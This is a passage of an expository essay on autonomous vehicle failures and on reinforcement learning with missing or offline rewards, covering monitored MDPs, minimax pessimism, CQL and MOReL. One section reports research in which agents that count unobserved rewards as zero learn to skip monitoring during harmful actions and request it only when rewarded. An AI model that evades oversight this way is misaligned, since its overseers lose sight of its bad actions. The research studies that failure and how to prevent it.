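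California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules, adopted in April, that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report immobilized cars, and the department can limit the size of a fleet. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that from July, police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

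The 30-second limit would have applied to the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the line, but it covers calls from first responders, not requests from the cars. The two-minute rule applies to those requests indirectly, because a car that won't move without an answer may not leave a closed area in time.

Waymo cars caused gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks. The mayor wrote to the state that manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, and he asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a congressman's proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

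In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A storm, like a power cut, can affect many cars at once. The causes in July and November were partly different, since some of the cars on 4 July had run out of power, so these failures don't show that the new rule for dark signals is ineffective.

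A fleet that stops too readily in one situation can still proceed too readily in another. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV also barred Waymo from California freeways that month, after three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi started to pull over while she was pinned under it. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet and caused severe injuries. She survived.

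After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it in place, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator. The choice depended on who or what else was involved, the point of impact on the car and how severe the crash seemed. In many cases the software used the fallback of pulling over, which prevents the kind of lane obstruction that Waymo's cars later caused. It could make the wrong choice if a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

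Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the incident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes three errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and misjudged where the car itself was. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

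*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), which draws on both investigations, adds that the software had lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her. When the robotaxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run over what was presumably a person. The software didn't detect that the robotaxi was dragging her, although her legs were partly in view of one of its cameras.

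Like a thermostat with a stuck thermometer, the robotaxi's software had no sign that its information was wrong, so nothing prompted it to act more cautiously. The camera could have supplied the missing feedback, but the software didn't recognize what was in the image. A Waymo car at a dark signal was better off in this respect because its software detected its own uncertainty and requested help.

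*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian could have prevented the dragging. This would work only if the rule didn't depend on the car classifying the crash correctly, which it had failed to do. A car that mistakes the crash for a side impact would not apply a rule for pedestrians. It would be safer to require confirmation after any collision, or at least after any that might involve a person.

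If the car had stayed put, it would have blocked the lane, with the woman still trapped, until help arrived. But a blocked lane can be cleared, while moving 20 feet caused an injury that nobody could undo. The federal recall notice, NHTSA (2023), gives the same reason for the repair: further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

The notice covers 950 vehicles, so this fault was also common to a whole fleet, but only an unusual crash would trigger it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. The department said one reason was that Cruise hadn't disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had dragged the woman.

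Waiting for a person to confirm makes much more sense after a collision than during a blackout. Collisions with people are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so a remote worker could usually answer quickly, and a wrong movement can kill. Some learning systems ask a mentor before risky actions for similar reasons. In a blackout, hundreds of cars may need an answer in the same hour, and drivers already have a workable rule for crossing when traffic lights are out.

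## A learning agent whose supervisor stops giving rewards

A learning agent may lose its supervisor before it has learned what the supervisor wants, whereas a robotaxi that gets no answer from a remote worker already has a complete set of driving rules. The agent still gets state feedback but no longer gets the outcome signal.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation mathematically. In its example, a household robot gets rewards from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out and no sensor covers that spot, it receives no reward, good or bad. The water may dry before the owner comes back, so nobody complains. Spilling it was still a bad action, because the owner would have objected if present.

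### The environment and the monitor

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the probability of each next state and the reward based only on the current state and action. A monitored Markov decision process adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. In the household example, the monitor's state could be whether the owner is at home, its action could be a request for feedback, and its reward could be a small penalty for bothering the owner.

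After every action, the environment produces a reward. The monitor then gives the agent either this reward or the symbol ⊥, which means the agent observes no reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the total of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. This total includes rewards the agent never observes.

The monitor affects what the agent observes but not how good its actions are, so the task stays the same when a supervisor leaves. A robot that has learned from its owner that spilling water is bad can use this knowledge when the owner is out.

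### Why a missing reward is not zero

A programmer might record a missing reward as zero. Parisi and colleagues show what goes wrong, using an example with three places in a row, A, B and C. Of the two moves between A and B, one has a reward of −10 and the other +2. The two moves between B and C have rewards of −1 and +1. The agent can ask for monitoring on any move without a penalty, and it observes the reward only if it asks.

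The best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, which earns zero per round trip. A round trip between A and B earns −8. But an agent that counts missing rewards as zero can skip monitoring on the −10 move and ask for it on the +2 move, so it records a gain of 2 per trip. After ten round trips, it has recorded +20 but earned −80.

An agent that counts missing rewards as zero has an incentive to avoid supervision whenever it does something bad. The researchers trained agents in a grid of nine cells, with a goal worth 1, penalty cells worth −10, and a deduction of 0.2 for asking for monitoring. The agents that counted missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells unmonitored, then asked for monitoring as they reached the goal. A route across one penalty cell earns −9.2, but the agent calculates 0.8 because it counts the unmonitored −10 as zero.

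Discarding every step without a reward also failed, though it seems safer. Agents trained this way learned only about monitored actions, so they incurred a penalty for monitoring at every step. In a version where a button switched the monitor on and off, they moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

A third kind of agent kept an average of the rewards it had observed for each action in each cell and used this average whenever a reward was missing, which is a form of certainty equivalence. It learned the best policy in all three versions of the grid and stopped incurring the penalty for monitoring once it no longer needed monitoring. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, can observe every reward under some conditions, and never receives a false reward.

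If the supervisor leaves after the agent has learned the rewards, the agent has no reason to act less. Actions that the supervisor has never rated are a harder case.

### Why optimism fails

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically. They assign a high value to any action they have little data on, which leads the agent to try it. If the result is worse than estimated, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else. In this way the agent corrects its overestimates, as long as it observes the results.

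*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent that starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin one step to the left and a large coin at the far right. The agent can observe a coin's value only after pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. Suppose it initially estimates both coins at 10, each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and the large coin is eight steps away. The small coin then looks worth 9 and the large one 4.3. Pressing the button would only add a penalty to either plan, so an agent acting on these estimates goes left without pressing it.

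The agent therefore takes the left coin without pressing the button. It observes no reward, so its estimate stays at 10 and it makes the same choice in every later episode. The controllers that turned themselves off stopped learning because they hardly acted, but this agent learns just as little while acting all the time.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called Directed Exploration-Exploitation. At each step, it finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often. If the agent has tried that combination too rarely for the time elapsed, it goes to that state and takes that action, whatever the expected reward. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The agent will press the button sooner or later, because the algorithm makes it try every combination. This also makes the algorithm slow in large worlds, since it spends as much effort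 on irrelevant combinations as on important ones.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

No exploration method can reveal a reward that the monitor always hides. If two monitored problems differ only in such rewards, every policy produces the same observations in both, so the agent cannot tell them apart. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every problem that the agent cannot distinguish from it, and unsolvable otherwise. If the monitor hides every reward, the agent can learn nothing about its task.

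Kazemipour and colleagues write that a problem is unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. By the original definition, this is true only if the hidden reward could change the best policy. For example, an agent that already has an action earning the highest possible reward can choose it whatever the other actions are worth.

For unsolvable problems, both papers propose a minimax rule, which chooses the policy with the best result in the worst indistinguishable case. There can be infinitely many such cases, but lowering a hidden reward never improves a policy's result. The worst case for every policy is therefore the one in which all hidden rewards have the lowest possible value, r_min, so the agent can set them all to r_min and solve the problem as an ordinary decision process. This is the simplest form of pessimism, since the agent assumes the lowest value the evidence allows.

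The rule treats doing nothing like any other action. Suppose a household robot has received rewards for turning off an empty stove but never for leaving it on. The rule then assigns the value r_min to leaving it on, so the robot turns the stove off. A minimax agent acts less only where it has learned that acting less is acceptable.

### A choice with one hidden outcome

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that can go up, right or left. Going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. The table uses the rewards from one of their experiments, where gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and a snake −10.

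| Action | Observed reward | Value under optimism | Value if missing means zero | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Left | never | 1 | 0 | −10 |

An optimistic agent goes left forever, while a minimax agent tries left until it concludes that the result of that action will stay hidden, and then always goes up.

An agent that counts the missing reward as zero also goes to the gold, but only by luck. If the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same, but gold would be worth −0.9 and the agent would go left.

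If the chest is on the left, the minimax agent gives up 0.9 every time. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the stakes. An agent that maximised its average reward would go left only if it were at least 92% sure of finding the chest, so with these numbers the minimax agent would make the same choice at most levels of confidence. If the penalty for meeting the snake were only 0.1 instead of 10, a probability of 19% would be enough to justify going left, and the minimax rule would often be too cautious. The rule ignores probabilities, which is an advantage only when the agent has no good evidence about them.

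### The algorithm

Kazemipour and colleagues designed an algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, that learns a minimax policy by trial and error. It is named after an older method, model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The algorithm records the average rewards and where each action led, and uses this record to plan each episode with a three-part rule.

The first part gives each unknown quantity its own bonus. When the algorithm evaluates an action, it uses

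average environment reward + βₑ/√Nₑ + average monitor reward + βₘ/√Nₘ + β/√N.

Nₑ is the number of times the agent has observed the environment's reward for this action in this situation. Nₘ is the number of times it has taken the monitor action in the current monitor state, and N is the count for the full combination of environment and monitor. The three β values are constants that set how strongly the agent explores, and the last bonus is for uncertainty about where the action leads. Each bonus shrinks as its count rises. Because Nₑ doesn't depend on the monitor's state, a reward the agent observes while the owner is at home also improves its estimate for when the owner is out.

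With this part alone, the agent would fail in the same way as the agent in the corridor. If the monitor always hides a reward, Nₑ stays at zero and the agent keeps returning. The second part replaces the first two terms with r_min while Nₑ is zero. The agent is still optimistic about rewards it has observed a few times, but it assumes the lowest possible value for those it has never observed.

Pessimism creates a new problem when the monitor reveals a reward only occasionally. Suppose it does so in 5% of attempts. After 20 attempts, there is still a 36% chance that the agent has observed nothing, and if it has already given up on the action, it will never find out that the reward was good. The third part of the algorithm deals with this by reserving some episodes for finding observable rewards. In these "observe" episodes, the agent plans as if its reward for an action were

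1 − e^(−c/n) + β_obs/√n,

where n is the number of times it has tried the full combination, and c and β_obs are constants. The first term applies only to environment rewards that it has never observed. It is the highest chance of observing the reward that is still plausible after n failures. If c is 3, "plausible" means that n failures in a row would have a probability of at least 5%. The term is then 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent searches persistently at first and then less and less.

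In its other episodes, called "optimize" episodes, the agent follows the pessimistic plan. A schedule sets the number of each kind. For the benchmarks, the target number of observe episodes after k episodes was the logarithm of k to the base 1.005, so roughly the first 1,460 episodes are nearly all observe episodes, but only about 1,850 of the first 10,000 are. The agent therefore does most of its testing early and acts cautiously later, once repeated failures to observe a reward have become good evidence that it is permanently hidden.

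### How well it worked

The main test of pessimism used a grid called Bottleneck, with the gold, chest and snake values from the table above. Some cells had a true reward of −10 that the agent could never observe. A button switched the monitor on or off, and the agent lost 0.2 reward per step while it was on. The best minimax policy was to switch off the monitor if necessary and take the shortest route to the chest that avoided the snake and the cells with unobservable rewards.

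Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy, even when the monitor, while on, revealed rewards on only 5% of steps. The older method, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, did not. It started with random estimates between −0.1 and 0.1 for all rewards, and it kept walking through the hidden cells because it never observed their rewards and so never corrected its estimates for them. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that it would eventually find the minimax policy if all its estimates started at a pessimistic −10. When they tested this, it still learned more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB, especially with complicated monitors, because it explored less efficiently.

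With pessimism removed, the new algorithm did well when every reward was observable, but it visited the hidden cells endlessly when some rewards were not. With pessimism kept but observe episodes removed, it did well if the monitor always revealed observable rewards, because one visit was enough to find out which rewards were observable. When the monitor revealed them only 5% of the time, the algorithm gave up too early and failed.

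The researchers also compared the two methods on 48 benchmarks that combined small worlds with different monitors. In some, the agent had to pay for feedback or guess which of several supporters was present. The new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five. These results are little help in judging pessimism, because the agent had some way to observe every reward. The evidence for pessimism comes from Bottleneck, where the hidden cells were as bad as the agent assumed. If those cells had held high rewards, the same policy would have avoided them and earned less than it could have.

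In the 5% version of Bottleneck, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax policy, because it didn't have to search for rewards it knew were permanently hidden.

### What the guarantee covers

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, suitable constants give the agent a probability of at least 1 − δ of following a near-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. Near-optimal here means that the policy's expected total reward from the current state is within ε of the minimax value. This was the first such result for monitored problems, and it applies to both solvable and unsolvable ones.

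The limit on the number of bad steps grows with the number of states and actions and is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest chance of observing any reward that is observable at all. The limit is therefore 20 times higher for a monitor that reveals rewards 5% of the time than for one that always reveals them. The researchers use a simpler problem to show that no algorithm could improve much on this dependence on ρ, because an agent needs about 1/ρ attempts to observe a reward that is revealed with probability ρ.

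The guarantee is less useful for making predictions in practice. The limit is proportional to 1/ε³ and to 1/(1−γ)⁵, where γ is the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 100,000 times larger. The constants in the proof are also impractical, and the researchers tuned their own values by hand.

### What the agent needs to know and can afford

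The bound on bad steps doesn't limit how bad they are. During observe episodes, the algorithm plans only to reveal unknown rewards and ignores those already known, so the agent may walk over a snake on its way to an unexplored cell. The benchmark results don't include these losses, because the researchers measured performance in separate tests in which the agent didn't explore. Lower rewards during training harm nobody in a simulated grid, but a household robot that tried every unrated action dozens of times could flood the kitchen.

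The agent must also know r_min. Suppose the only route to a chest worth 1 goes through one cell with a hidden reward. If the designer sets r_min to −10, the route is worth −9 in the worst case, and the agent avoids it. If r_min is −0.5, the route is worth 0.5 in the worst case, and the agent takes it. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, so its caution comes entirely from the designer's estimate of the lowest possible reward. If the designer chose −0.5 and the cell's true reward is −10, the worst-case guarantee does not hold.

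A third condition is that the monitor is truthful, meaning it reveals either the real reward or nothing. If a supervisor praised the wrong action, or a faulty sensor always reported +1, the agent would become confident in a false value. False feedback can be worse than none, as with the wrong glucose readings in an insulin pump. The agent's pessimistic rule applies only when a reward is missing, so it doesn't protect against false rewards.

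The algorithm's remaining optimism helps only if the supervisor comes back. Suppose βₑ is 0.5 and the agent has observed a reward of 0 for one action, tried once, and an average reward of 0.3 for another, tried 100 times. Leaving out the other terms, it values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.35. While the supervisor is there, choosing the first action soon corrects the estimate. If the supervisor leaves for good, Nₑ for that action stays at one, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps choosing the worse action. The effect would be small in the benchmarks, which used a βₑ of only 0.0005, but an agent that knows its supervisor won't return should drop this bonus.

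If the supervisor is only out for the day, the agent can wait. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the household robot could try new actions when it knows that its owner is at home and act cautiously when the owner is out. Waiting does little harm if the task isn't urgent, and trying an action that nobody can rate provides no information about the reward.

### When a learned reward can replace a missing one

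All these methods store a separate table entry for every situation, so they can't infer that watering a plant in the bedroom is probably as good as watering one in the kitchen. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) used neural networks to make such inferences. They simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. This small world has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table.

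In one experiment, the robot received rewards only in the left half of the room. A network learned from those rewards to predict rewards, and the robot used its predictions in both halves. It watered the plants on the right about as well as those on the left. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero neglected the plants on the right and often spilled water on the floor.

This problem is unsolvable by the definition for tables, because nothing the robot observes rules out a world in which watering plants on the right is bad. The network succeeds because it treats similar situations alike, which in effect excludes such worlds. A minimax agent that treated them as possible would assume that watering on the right is bad and let the plants dry out.

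The network's assumption is correct only in some environments. In a second experiment, the researchers put four cacti in the right half, where watering one reduced the score by 1 point. The robot had never received a reward for watering a cactus, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The network could distinguish the two because each kind of plant had its own code in the robot's input, but nothing in its training data indicated that the difference mattered.

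Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this failure, which they call overgeneralization, by dividing the network's average squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and about two billion with them. The second ratio exaggerates the difference because its divisor, the error on visible rewards, was almost zero. A deployed robot couldn't calculate the ratio because that requires knowing the hidden rewards.

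The robot can, however, check whether several networks make similar predictions. In the last experiment, the researchers trained 500 networks from different random starting points on the same visible rewards. The networks' predictions were similar for familiar plants but varied more for unfamiliar ones. To choose a cautious policy, the researchers repeatedly drew ten networks and used only the lowest prediction, or the average of the lowest five. This is less pessimistic than using r_min, because a reward the robot has never observed gets a low value only if some of the networks predict one.

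With a single network, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, almost as often as the ordinary plants in the same half of the room. Using the lowest of ten predictions cut this by about 80%, and the robot watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often than with a single network. Using the lowest five worked almost as well. Some of the improvement probably came from having many networks rather than from pessimism, because a policy based on the average of all ten predictions also watered unfamiliar plants less often than the single network did.

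The results show that the robot became more cautious, but not that it earned more, since the researchers don't report whether the unfamiliar plants needed water. The robot also had more information than in the experiment with the cacti on the right. This time the monitored half contained cacti too, so the networks had learned that some plants are better left dry. If every plant in the training data had needed water, all 500 networks might have predicted a reward for watering a cactus, and choosing the lowest of ten wrong predictions would not have stopped the robot from watering it.

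## An agent trained only on past records

The plant-watering robot lost some of its rewards, but it could still try actions and see where they led. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try anything while it learns and has only a fixed log of what someone or something else did. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Researchers call the source of the log the behavior policy, which can be a doctor, a driver, an older controller or a mixture of several.

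Training only on past records suits tasks where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) mentions health records and recordings of human driving as possible training data. The finished policy still gets state feedback when it runs; a robot, for example, can measure the position of its legs. But during training the agent gets no feedback on what its own choices would have done.

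### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

Suppose a log covers ten actions that are all worth 0, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. Nine of the actions appear 100 times each, and the tenth appears once. The highest average among the nine is typically about 0.15. The tenth action's only result is higher than this in about 44% of logs, and in those logs that result averages about 0.9. An agent that picks the action with the highest average would then overestimate the action's value by about 0.9 on average. Even if the tenth action were worth −0.5, the agent would pick it about a quarter of the time.

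Each average is an unbiased estimate, but choosing the action with the highest average introduces bias, because it favors estimates that happen to be too high. The errors are largest for actions that are rare in the records. Jin and colleagues call the link between the agent's choice and the error in its estimate a spurious correlation, because both come from the same data.

In longer tasks, the error spreads to earlier steps. Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, by training it towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount for each step of delay. The maximum covers every possible action a′, including those missing from the log, for which a neural network still produces estimates. If it gives 10 to an unrecorded action that is really worth 2, and γ is 0.9, the error adds 7.2 to the value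 of the step before and about 6.5 to the one before that. An offline agent can't correct the estimate by trying the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a simple table of values has the same problem, because the maximum can be an entry that still holds its random starting value.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of an agent that failed badly when trained only on past records. The paper's tests use D4RL, a set of standard logs on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. One log shows only an expert making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run. A network that imitated this log scored 107. Soft actor-critic, a successful online algorithm, scored −1.9 after training on the same log, worse than a random policy.

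An agent can therefore fail to learn even from good data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which two identical networks trained on the same stream of experience from Atari video games. Only one network chose the actions, so the stream included the results of its mistakes but not those of the passive network. The passive network generally failed to learn the games properly. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

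### Adding or subtracting a margin

A learner can allow for uncertainty by attaching a margin to each average. Suppose the margin is 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

| Action | Trials | Average | Margin | Average minus margin | Average plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

A learner that adds the margin chooses B, which is sensible if it will see the results. If B is really worth 0.5, B's upper value falls below A's after about 70 more trials, and the learner returns to A having lost about 7 in total. If B is really worth 0.8, the learner gains 0.2 on every choice from then on.

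Offline, B's upper value stays at 1.30, so an agent that adds the margin keeps choosing B, much like the optimistic agent in the corridor that kept taking the small coin. An agent that subtracts the margin chooses A, and would prefer B only after 19 trials of B averaging 0.80. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats subtracting the margin instead of adding it as a design principle for offline learning.

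This pessimism varies in degree, because the penalty shrinks as the evidence grows. By contrast, the minimax agents assumed the worst about rewards that were permanently hidden from them.

### What the theory guarantees

Jin and colleagues built a complete algorithm on this subtraction, called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it calculates

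Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a),

where Γ is the margin. It then picks the action with the highest Q̂ in each state and uses that value for the step before.

Suppose that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action. Then the policy's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's own path. To prove this for a single decision, note that the chosen action is worth at least its lower value. This is at least as high as the best action's lower value, because the agent chooses the action with the highest lower value. The best action's lower value is at most twice its margin below its true worth. If the margins in the example are valid, the agent therefore loses at most 0.06 when A is the better action and at most 1.0 when B is.

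This bound doesn't include the margins of bad actions, so the log needs to cover only what the best policy would do. If it covers that well, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√K for K recorded episodes, so quadrupling the records halves it. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

The theorem holds however the person who made the log chose actions, even if they had hostile intent. But it assumes that each reward and next state depends only on the recorded state and action, and that the agent will later act in the same environment. Medical records can violate the first assumption. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked ill in ways they didn't write down, the drug will appear harmful, and a larger log will shrink the margin without removing the error.

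The margin also has to be wide enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality guarantees that a margin of 1/√n covers the error for a given action at least 73% of the time. Guaranteeing 95% requires a margin 1.36 times as large.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that for a single decision, if the policy that produced the log already chose well, picking the most frequently recorded action can improve faster with more data than using even a valid margin.

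### Conservative Q-learning

Large problems rarely repeat a state exactly, so a neural network has no simple trial counts from which to calculate a margin. Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning, or CQL, avoids estimating uncertainty. It adds a penalty to the quantity that the network minimizes in training, which becomes

α · average of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)] + ½ · average of [Q(s, a_log) − target]².

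Here a_log is the recorded action, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Log Σ exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the recorded one.

Suppose the network assigns a value of 2 to a recorded action and 5 to an unrecorded one. The smooth maximum is 5.05, and the bracket is 3.05. Training pushes the unrecorded value down and the recorded value up equally hard. The squared error keeps the recorded value near its target, but the records contain no data on the unrecorded action, so its value keeps falling until it is below the recorded one.

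A simpler version of the penalty leaves out the term for the recorded action and can underestimate the value of every action. Including that term may make some individual estimates too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the estimated average value of the actions the policy takes is still no higher than the true average.

They also show that the penalty works as a charge for departing from the log. In each state the charge is proportional to

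Σₐ π(a)·[π(a)/π_β(a) − 1],

where π(a) is the new policy's probability of taking action a and π_β(a) is the behavior policy's. Copying the log exactly costs 0. Always taking an action that the log contains half of the time costs 1, and always taking one that it contains 10% of the time costs 9.

CQL's biggest gains in the original tests came from logs that mixed good and bad behavior. On a mixture of random and expert movements by a one-legged hopper, it scored 110.5, against 11.1 for the best earlier method and 10.1 for imitation. On the expert half-cheetah log it scored 104.8, slightly less than imitation. With 1% of another agent's experience of five Atari games, CQL did best in all five, but with 10% it did best in only three. On one log of a robot hand manipulating a pen, it scored 40.3, against 56.9 for imitation.

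### MOReL's HALT state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds the pessimism into a learned model of the world. The algorithm trains four neural networks, each with different random initial weights, to predict the next state from the log. If their predictions for an action in a given state differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm treats that action as unknown in that state.

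It then builds an artificial world to plan in, where known actions lead where the model predicts and unknown actions lead to HALT, a state with no exit and a reward of −κ at every step. With a γ of 0.99, entering HALT brings a total reward of about −100κ, so the planner searches for a policy that rarely enters it. The policy can still differ from the log wherever the model is reliable, for example by joining the good parts of two recordings.

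HALT exists only in this planning world. A real robot running the finished policy still acts when it reaches an unfamiliar state, possibly badly. An engineer who wants it to stop there has to add a fallback, perhaps by running the same disagreement test during operation.

HALT also deters the planner only if it is worse than continuing. If ordinary steps had a reward of −2 and κ were 1, the planner would take the quickest way into HALT. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar end state with a reward of zero, which could cause this problem in tasks where ordinary rewards are negative.

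Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on 20 combinations of simulated robots and logs. It scored best on 12, while the strongest rival scored best on 5. Its average on 12 D4RL logs was 64.4, compared with 54.9 for CQL. Its performance depended heavily on the quality of the log. With a four-legged "ant", MOReL scored 3,663 using a log from a partly trained policy and 1,001 using a log of random movements.

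A planner without HALT did about as well as several earlier methods at first, but in three of the four environments its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. Kidambi and colleagues think it had begun to exploit errors in the model. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that their published code has no HALT state and uses a considerably different penalty from the one in their paper. The results therefore support penalizing unreliable predictions in general more than they support HALT as Kidambi and colleagues define it.

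### Where offline methods stand

Later comparisons were less favorable to both methods. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, tested ten algorithms on nine logs, and none did well on all of them. The strongest overall were ReBRAC, which keeps its policy close to the log, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from recorded actions. MOReL and two similar methods did not beat imitation on any log outside simulated locomotion. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their own combined algorithm because "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity".

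Pessimistic methods are still competitive. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of results on 12 locomotion logs. CQL averages 61.6, and the best method, VIPO, which is also pessimistic, averages 83.6. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) describes a successor to CQL that learns from longer stretches of each recording. This makes its estimates less pessimistic and keeps them closer to the value of the recorded behavior. It beat methods that learn from single steps.

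Imitation has improved too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imitation alone can match many offline methods if the network can represent several ways of doing a task. On one hopper log, such a network raised imitation's score from 52.9 to 71.7, though MOReL scored 95.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing imitation first, because if a more complicated algorithm can't beat it, the log may not contain enough information.

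Many published scores also rely on feedback that the agents supposedly don't have. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers often train many versions of a policy, test them in the real environment and report the best. Ni and colleagues say they tuned their method this way, following common practice. A hospital can't test many policies on patients to choose α, so it should expect worse results than the benchmarks suggest.

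### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that some offline agents hardly need correct rewards. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms.

An algorithm called ATAC, trained on logs of hopping robots with wrong rewards, often did better than either imitation or the policy that had produced the logs. It sometimes did better than when it was trained with the true rewards. Even when the rewards were negated, so that moving forward fast was the worst choice, the robots still hopped forward.

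When a hopper falls, the recording stops, so the log contains nothing about what comes next, and a pessimistic agent gives whatever comes next a low value. To avoid this, the agent has to stay in states from which the recordings continue. In most of these logs, the longest recordings also show the best hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximizes whatever reward is in the log, among policies that stay within the log's coverage over the long term. If all of those policies are good, wrong rewards do little harm.

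An agent that imitates the log lacks this long-term view, so it can take a common action that leads to a situation the log doesn't cover. In a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, an imitating agent failed, but a pessimistic agent reached the key even when trained with each of three kinds of wrong reward.

The effect disappeared when an agent could stay within the log without performing well. All half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When a log mixed mediocre and expert running, their scores fell further as the rewards became less accurate. CQL with wrong rewards almost completely failed on logs of a two-legged walker, although the paper also lists it among the algorithms that reached expert level on the expert walker log. Varied logs also weakened the effect, since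 they contain more ways to stay within the log. Collecting more diverse data can therefore make an agent more dependent on correct rewards.

### The log's habits, good and bad

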